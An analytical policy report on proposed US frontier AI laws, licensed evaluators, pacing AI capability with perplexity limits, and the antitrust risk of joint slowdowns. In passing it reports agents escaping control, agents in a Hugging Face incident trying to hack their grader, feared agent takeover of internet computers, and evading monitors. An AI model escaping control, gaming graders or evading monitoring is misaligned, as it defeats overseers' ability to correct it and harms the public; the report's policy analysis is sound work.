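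| Later changes | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | The department writes minimum requirements and reviews those for frameworks every year |

The two bills are more alike than they seemed in the public argument. Each gives the federal government only one procedure for stopping a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act applies this limit even to the President. Both also leave states free to protect children.

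The FRONTIER Act also has weaknesses. Evaluators have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and a developer can make large claims about benefits. If an evaluator finds the safeguards inadequate but the danger isn't imminent, the Secretary cannot use an emergency order. The developer has to explain how it will respond to the evaluator's recommendations. The bill doesn't require it to carry them out, though later regulations might. The largest developers would still choose their own evaluators from among those with a licence.

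The bill's first version, a discussion draft in June, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor. The July text's override of state law has no end date. In return, the July text would require a yearly outside audit much like the one in Illinois and let state attorneys general sue developers. It would also require developers to report within 72 hours if they lose control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. That requirement would probably have covered the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which SB 53 might not cover.

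### Licensed evaluators

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expects that without licensing standards, evaluators will compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. His prediction seems sound, since developers would choose and pay their own evaluators. The FRONTIER Act reduces the problem by requiring each evaluator to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. An evaluator loses its licence if a model it has verified proves too dangerous, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

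Licensing also leaves room for better tests. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, praises the bill for licensing evaluators "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Evaluators would propose their own benchmarks and have to keep them up to date. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry opponents had attacked the June version's "aggressive auditing regime", so at least some companies expect these evaluators to be demanding.

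### Would the draft make a model harder to stop?

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was "viscerally angry" about the draft. Calvin argues that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. He also objects that the judge would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale.

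Calvin's second objection is weaker than it looks, because the department's whole case would be about the harm the model might do. His first is stronger. States would lose little immediately, since the laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on disclosure, audits and penalties. But the draft would stop states from creating a power to block models later, and the federal power it offers in exchange would be slow and hard to use.

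Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. In June it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk. Hashim calls the draft the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". The FRONTIER Act gives such a company little protection at first. The Secretary would issue the provisional order and then either hear the objection or choose a hearing officer to do so. Unless the developer had a constitutional claim, it might wait about six weeks before it could challenge the order in court, and a hostile Secretary could do it a lot of damage in that time.

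Mowshowitz accepts that officials might abuse the power but thinks the government has to stop a model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. He also points out that the workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary suspend a model for a few days and requiring a judge to approve any extension. This would give the developer an independent hearing much sooner than the FRONTIER Act does, without leaving the model on sale until the hearing.

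Hashim says Anthropic's draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. A developer's inside knowledge is especially useful in these areas. The provisions that drew the most criticism were about who could restrain the developer, where its interests were most directly at stake.

### What has happened since

An Anthropic spokesperson at first defended the bill, telling Politico that it represented the company's published proposals and calling them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After a weekend of criticism, Cimino said the wording on state law was "not precise enough". He promised to make clear that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down its models, but on blocking he offered only further discussion.

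On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a more ambitious law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to slow progress at the frontier. A week later he said he had never read the October draft. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that his staff had gone beyond their task by producing a complete document, and that its language on state law was too broad. He added that Anthropic's position had not changed and that he would join its lobbying himself. The company appears not to have published a revised bill.

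The leak therefore changed what Anthropic says it wants, at least on state law, but its effect on Congress is harder to see. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a planned Senate bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, wrote it with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. In late October, Newsquawk (2026), a news service for investors, relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators had been close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic may have wanted the bill to be stronger, weaker or just different. If the report is accurate, one company's objections were enough to delay the most promising bill in the Senate.

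### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed a different route to a national law, in which states would first pass laws similar enough for Congress to turn them into a national standard later. This is known as "reverse federalism" because the states would in effect write the federal rule. The blueprint also called for a stronger federal testing centre, building on CAISI's work, and for duties only for the largest developers. In September OpenAI went further and asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned.

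An advantage of OpenAI's plan is that companies and officials would try out the rules before Congress fixed them for the whole country. But the usual reason to let states go first is that they can try different things, and OpenAI wants their laws to match. If most states copy California, Congress will have plenty of experience to draw on with frameworks in which developers choose their own danger thresholds, but almost none with a general ban on unreasonable risk like the one New York dropped. OpenAI's support for outside audits shows that the rules under its plan can become stricter over time, though only in ways that many states adopt.

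A stronger testing centre could make up for part of this, because states rarely have the staff to judge whether a model could help build a weapon. But the centre would need guaranteed access to models, and someone would need the power to act on its findings. Without that power, OpenAI's plan would improve the tests but make it no easier to stop a model that failed them.

### Do these rules protect the leaders from competition?

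Anthropic has faced the same complaint as OpenAI about the burden on smaller developers. Some social media users asked whether its regulatory strategy would put open-source competitors at a disadvantage, and the technology investor David Sacks has warned that safeguards could weigh more heavily on smaller companies, as EconoTimes reports. OpenAI's answer was to limit the duties to a handful of companies. Whether that is enough depends on the cutoff. The FRONTIER Act sets numerical cutoffs, using the same computing threshold as SB 53 and sorting developers by their size over the previous three years.

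| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework, pay for a yearly audit and register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

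A supporter quoted by Jay Obernolte's office says this lets smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". The arithmetic mostly supports this. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. The smallest company that needs one has spent about $333 million a year on AI, so the audit adds 1.5% to its costs. Its revenue may be as low as $17 million a year, in which case the audit would take 30% of it, but investors who have paid for the training can presumably pay for the audit too. The most expensive duty falls only on the largest companies, so it raises their costs and not those of their smaller rivals.

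The leading companies could still benefit indirectly. Every large developer would have to explain how its framework incorporates "widely-accepted" industry practices, and the leaders wrote many of those practices through the Frontier Model Forum. They might also hire most of the few qualified evaluators. And they would gain the most from an override of state law, because the toughest state duties apply to them. A federal rule that removes those duties without replacing them with equally strong ones is too lax for the public, even if it harms no competitor. This criticism fits Anthropic's October draft much better than the charge that the draft would crush small firms.

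The exemption in the FRONTIER Act may even be too generous. A developer counts as large only if it passes both the revenue and spending tests. A company that had raised $20 billion and sold nothing could train one of the most capable models in the world without publishing a framework or paying for an audit. The Commerce Department could not lower the revenue threshold to include such a company, because the bill allows it only to raise the thresholds.

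## Proposals to limit AI capability jointly, and the antitrust response

With no federal law in force, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed that the top developers jointly limit the capability of their models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the case in September 2026, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called on 30 November for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Such a limit would be both a safety standard and an agreement among competitors about how good their products may become. Agreements like that face strong suspicion under US antitrust law, so the companies sought an exemption. In October the US administration described the request as "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors.

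### Two calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

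Amodei's plan had three steps. Every frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not propose to halt training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough for researchers to learn from them how AI goes wrong.

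*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed within hours. OpenAI later made a more specific proposal. Altman and Brockman want developers to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". But *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) notes that their essay names nobody outside the companies to verify that developers respect the limits.

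### How perplexity works

Limiting AI capability requires a way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To test it, researchers give it new text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

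perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

Suppose the text is "The boiler ran dry" and each word is one token.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| boiler | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| ran | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| dry | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Average | | 1.151 |

The perplexity is exp(1.151), or about 3.16, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. Researchers usually quote the average in the last row, called the loss or log-perplexity.

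OpenAI has tracked this number privately since at least 2019. Its recent figures come from internal code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. A perplexity of 2, in the middle of that range, means the next token is about as hard for the model to predict as a coin toss.

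He proposed that developers commit not to cross "common limits" until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The passage bases the limits on "perplexity and other measurements" (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), but does not specify who would decide that developers had reached the milestone.

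### The case for measuring loss

Perplexity has remained useful for much longer than most tests of AI. Developers stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified once the best scores approached its ceiling, but they can still compare the perplexity of a 2022 model with that of a 2026 model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, accepts that perplexity has tracked progress remarkably well while benchmarks became obsolete. Perplexity also gives some warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for yet.

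In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate. At the new rate it takes less than five months, which leaves very little time to build better monitors.

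The acceleration may be partly an artefact of the test. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it splits text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for the change. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle these doubts without access to the private code.

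### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised loss as a research tool and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The main one is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's system rewards the attempts that score well. Kaplan compared loss with an internal Anthropic index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces these figures:

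| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The index is Anthropic's own, so the exact gaps deserve some caution. However, Don't Worry About the Vase draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data alone. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in loss, although OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time.

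Developers can also manipulate the measured loss. According to oaoage, Kaplan warned that changes to the training mix or the test format can affect it. Companies usually cheat on tests to get a better score, but under a ceiling they would want a worse one. A developer could, for example, remove code resembling the test from its training data, which would raise the measured loss but might leave the model almost as capable as before.

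His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to spend more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained this way learns whatever earns a high score, including tricks its developer never intended. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the program that graded them. Pretraining has its own dangers, but it doesn't reward a model for fooling a grader. Lorica adds that developers could find better training methods while the limit was in place, so capability might jump as soon as they lifted it.

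These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed something slightly different. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are more closely related to the dangers but harder to define. Anthropic had to clarify its own threshold for accelerated research this year, and METR then disagreed with the company's account of the acceleration.

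### Whom each measure would favour

A limit on loss per token could favour OpenAI because of how the models split text. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word. Suppose OpenAI's model splits "The boiler ran dry" into four tokens and Anthropic's splits it into six, and both give the whole sentence a probability of 1%. OpenAI's model has the loss of 1.15 calculated above, while Anthropic's has a loss of only 0.77. If the limit were 1.0, Anthropic's model would have crossed it and OpenAI's would not, although both predicted the sentence equally well.

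Developers could avoid this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. Both models would then score 0.26 per character. But each company tests its models on its own code, and one company's code may be easier to predict, so Kaplan says only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. A neutral tester with its own secret text could solve most of this problem if developers gave it access to their models before the later stages of training.

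Limiting computing power, which several existing laws use as their measure, would probably favour Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act both use 10^26 as their threshold. A developer that trains more efficiently could therefore build some of the world's most capable models without reaching that threshold. A limit based on Anthropic's capability index would close this loophole, but would give Anthropic the advantage of having designed the test.

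Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures would give the public a lot of information about how a company works, but they would be hard to use as limits because a developer can decide what counts as a task performed by AI and which projects count as research.

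The form of the limit matters as much as the unit, because a limit on the rate of progress protects the leader's position while a ceiling erodes it. If a leader scores 150 on some index and its rival 140, limiting both to 5 points of improvement a year keeps the rival behind for as long as the leader uses its full allowance. If both may instead improve freely up to 155, the rival can catch up completely. Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress when his company was ahead, while OpenAI proposed a ceiling.

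Critics noticed Anthropic's position at once. Trent wrote that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also observed that Anthropic was winning that race as it prepared to sell shares.

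But the companies have made some sacrifices. OpenAI gave up training time in September, Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models in November, and both published data that helps their competitors. Anthropic's chart included three unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that the latest, from November, was clearly more capable than anything the company sells. A company interested only in protecting its lead would have had little reason to show how large that lead was, though it might have hoped to impress investors.

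### Why a joint slowdown raises antitrust risk

A developer can slow down alone without breaking antitrust law, but agreeing with a competitor to do so creates legal risk. AI companies compete mainly by offering better models, so an agreement to delay improvements gives customers less for their money, much as an agreement to cut production does. It also lets each company spend less on research without worrying that a rival will overtake it.

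An awkward precedent for joint limits on AI is the US Justice Department's 1969 suit against the country's largest carmakers and their trade association for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled that year without a trial. AI developers would have a much more sympathetic case, because they would be holding back dangerous capabilities rather than a safety feature. But since the *Professional Engineers* ruling, defendants have not been able to argue that competition itself is too dangerous for the public.

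The risk depends a great deal on what the companies agree:

| Conduct | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One developer pauses by itself | Very low |
| Developers warn each other about attacks on their models | Low |
| Developers agree how to test a monitoring system, through an open process | Low to moderate |
| Developers agree on a ceiling for capability | High |
| Developers agree on dates for releasing models | Very high |

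A common test can help customers compare products while each developer still decides what to build and when to sell it, but a common ceiling on capability takes that decision away. Developers might argue that the ceiling makes their products safer and therefore more attractive to customers, and a judge might accept that if the limit were narrow and temporary. Few company lawyers would want to rely on that argument, because a successful plaintiff can collect triple damages.

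Proposing a joint limit in a public essay doesn't remove the antitrust risk. The FTC has treated an invitation to collude as unlawful in itself, even when part of it was made in public. In 2010 it settled with the truck-rental company U-Haul over allegations that U-Haul had invited a competitor to raise prices, including through remarks on a call with investors. An essay about preventing disasters is very different from a call for higher prices, but a company that publicly offers to stop if its competitors stop should still expect antitrust questions.

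Government support may not protect companies from antitrust liability either. Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the administration and AI companies, encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Altman has said that discussing perplexity could further the accord's goals. But the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend a scheme to raise petrol prices by pointing to officials' informal approval. Companies normally need a statute that grants them immunity.

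### The exemption request and two related bills

Amodei acknowledged the problem in September, writing that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". The companies may ask Congress for that support together, because the lobbying immunity that did not protect Allied Tube does protect direct appeals to legislators. An antitrust exemption for pacing would have to cover agreements on capability or speed, which are near the bottom of the table.

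The Banks–Schiff bill is much narrower. It concerns the sharing of threat information, so it would help a developer that wants to warn its rivals about, say, a way of tricking models into assisting a hacker. Such a warning doesn't restrict what any company can sell. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A statute would give developers more certainty, but they could do much of this sharing without one.

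There has also been an attempt to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. Congress passes this bill nearly every year, so legislators often attach measures that might not pass alone. But a short clause in a very long bill may get little scrutiny, and the wording of an exemption determines whether it covers a warning about hackers or an agreement to delay every new model.

### The response in the United States

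The chair of the FTC expressed doubts on 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay appeared. A subscriber lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, followed on 18 September. The "moat-digging" remark came in October. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) was just as dismissive that month, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse".

The government has some reason to be sceptical, because a leading company that says it needs protection from competition law deserves close questioning. But "moat-digging" describes a motive, and a self-interested request could still be necessary. If the developers are right that competition prevents each of them from slowing down alone, refusing an exemption leaves that problem unsolved unless the government writes its own rules.

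*Buist* is less than three months old, and US antitrust cases usually take years. Subscribers buy directly from the company, so federal law lets them seek triple damages if an unlawful agreement has cost them money. Proving an agreement is harder. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement at the start of a case, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. In mid-September the public record contained Amodei's proposal, a promise by Anthropic alone to admit evaluators, and friendly replies from rival executives. OpenAI's September pause would help a plaintiff only if there were evidence that OpenAI had arranged it with a competitor.

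### Europe and the United Kingdom

Neither the European Commission nor the UK's CMA appears to have taken a public position on the pacing proposals. Both could act against an agreement among US developers if it affected customers in their territory, so an exemption from Congress would not fully protect the companies.

EU law may be stricter on this point. The main EU treaty provision on cartels expressly covers agreements that "limit or control" technical development. The Commission used it against German carmakers that had agreed not to compete on cleaner exhausts. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Developers would have to persuade the Commission that a slower but safer path counts as progress.

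The CMA has taken a more flexible approach to agreements with environmental aims. In 2023 it published guidance on them and invited companies to discuss their plans informally before going ahead. It could offer AI developers something similar without new legislation, though an agreement to withhold better products would be harder to approve than most environmental schemes.

### What governments could do

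Suppose three developers want to agree not to train any model with a loss below 0.70 until an independent tester has approved their monitoring. Under present law they could sign the agreement and defend it in court if sued. They probably won't, because the possible damages are enormous and their lawyers can't predict the result. Each could adopt the same limit independently, but would have to trust the others not to abandon theirs.

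The developers could reduce the uncertainty by using existing procedures to seek guidance. They could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Officials could attach conditions, such as an expiry date or a ban on discussing prices, and the agencies can change their view if the limit turns out to serve the companies more than the public. But a letter doesn't prevent subscribers from suing, and a later administration could take a different view.

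The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about this choice in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standards body could address the safety concerns under existing law. A third favoured a review letter but lacked confidence in the present agencies. A fourth, who did not trust the major developers' incentives, wanted advance regulation of AI instead. At least one was willing to consider an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without one would be a slippery slope.

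The experts' preference for guidance is sensible for common tests and warnings about threats, but less convincing for a ceiling on capability. If the 1978 ruling prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition, a favorable letter from the Justice Department won't change what a judge must decide in a private lawsuit. The Chamber reports the balance of opinion without giving numbers, so its findings are useful mainly for the arguments.

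Congress could solve that problem with a supervised exemption, which would protect the agreement only while a public agency approved its terms and monitored how the companies carried it out. The Defense Production Act, a possible model, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they join a government-sponsored voluntary agreement, provided the attorney general has found that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An agency supervising the three developers would have to check the loss figures, hear from smaller competitors and customers, and decide when the monitoring was good enough. To supervise them effectively, it would need staff who understood the technology and were not all borrowed from the developers.

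Public rules would remove the need for an agreement. If Congress set the limit, companies would be obeying the law by following it and could face a penalty for ignoring it. A private pact has no comparable sanction and wouldn't cover a developer that refused to join. Amodei moved in this direction in his second essay, asking for legislation that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability for harm. This differs considerably from Anthropic's October draft, which would have overridden state law.

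But legislation would be slow. At the pace METR measured, OpenAI's loss falls by about 0.06 in the time Congress might take to hold a few hearings, so a number in a statute could be obsolete before it took effect. Congress could instead require the limit and let an agency set the figure and change the measure when developers learn to game it. The agency would still depend on the companies for data, but it could require the same test from all of them and publish its reasons.
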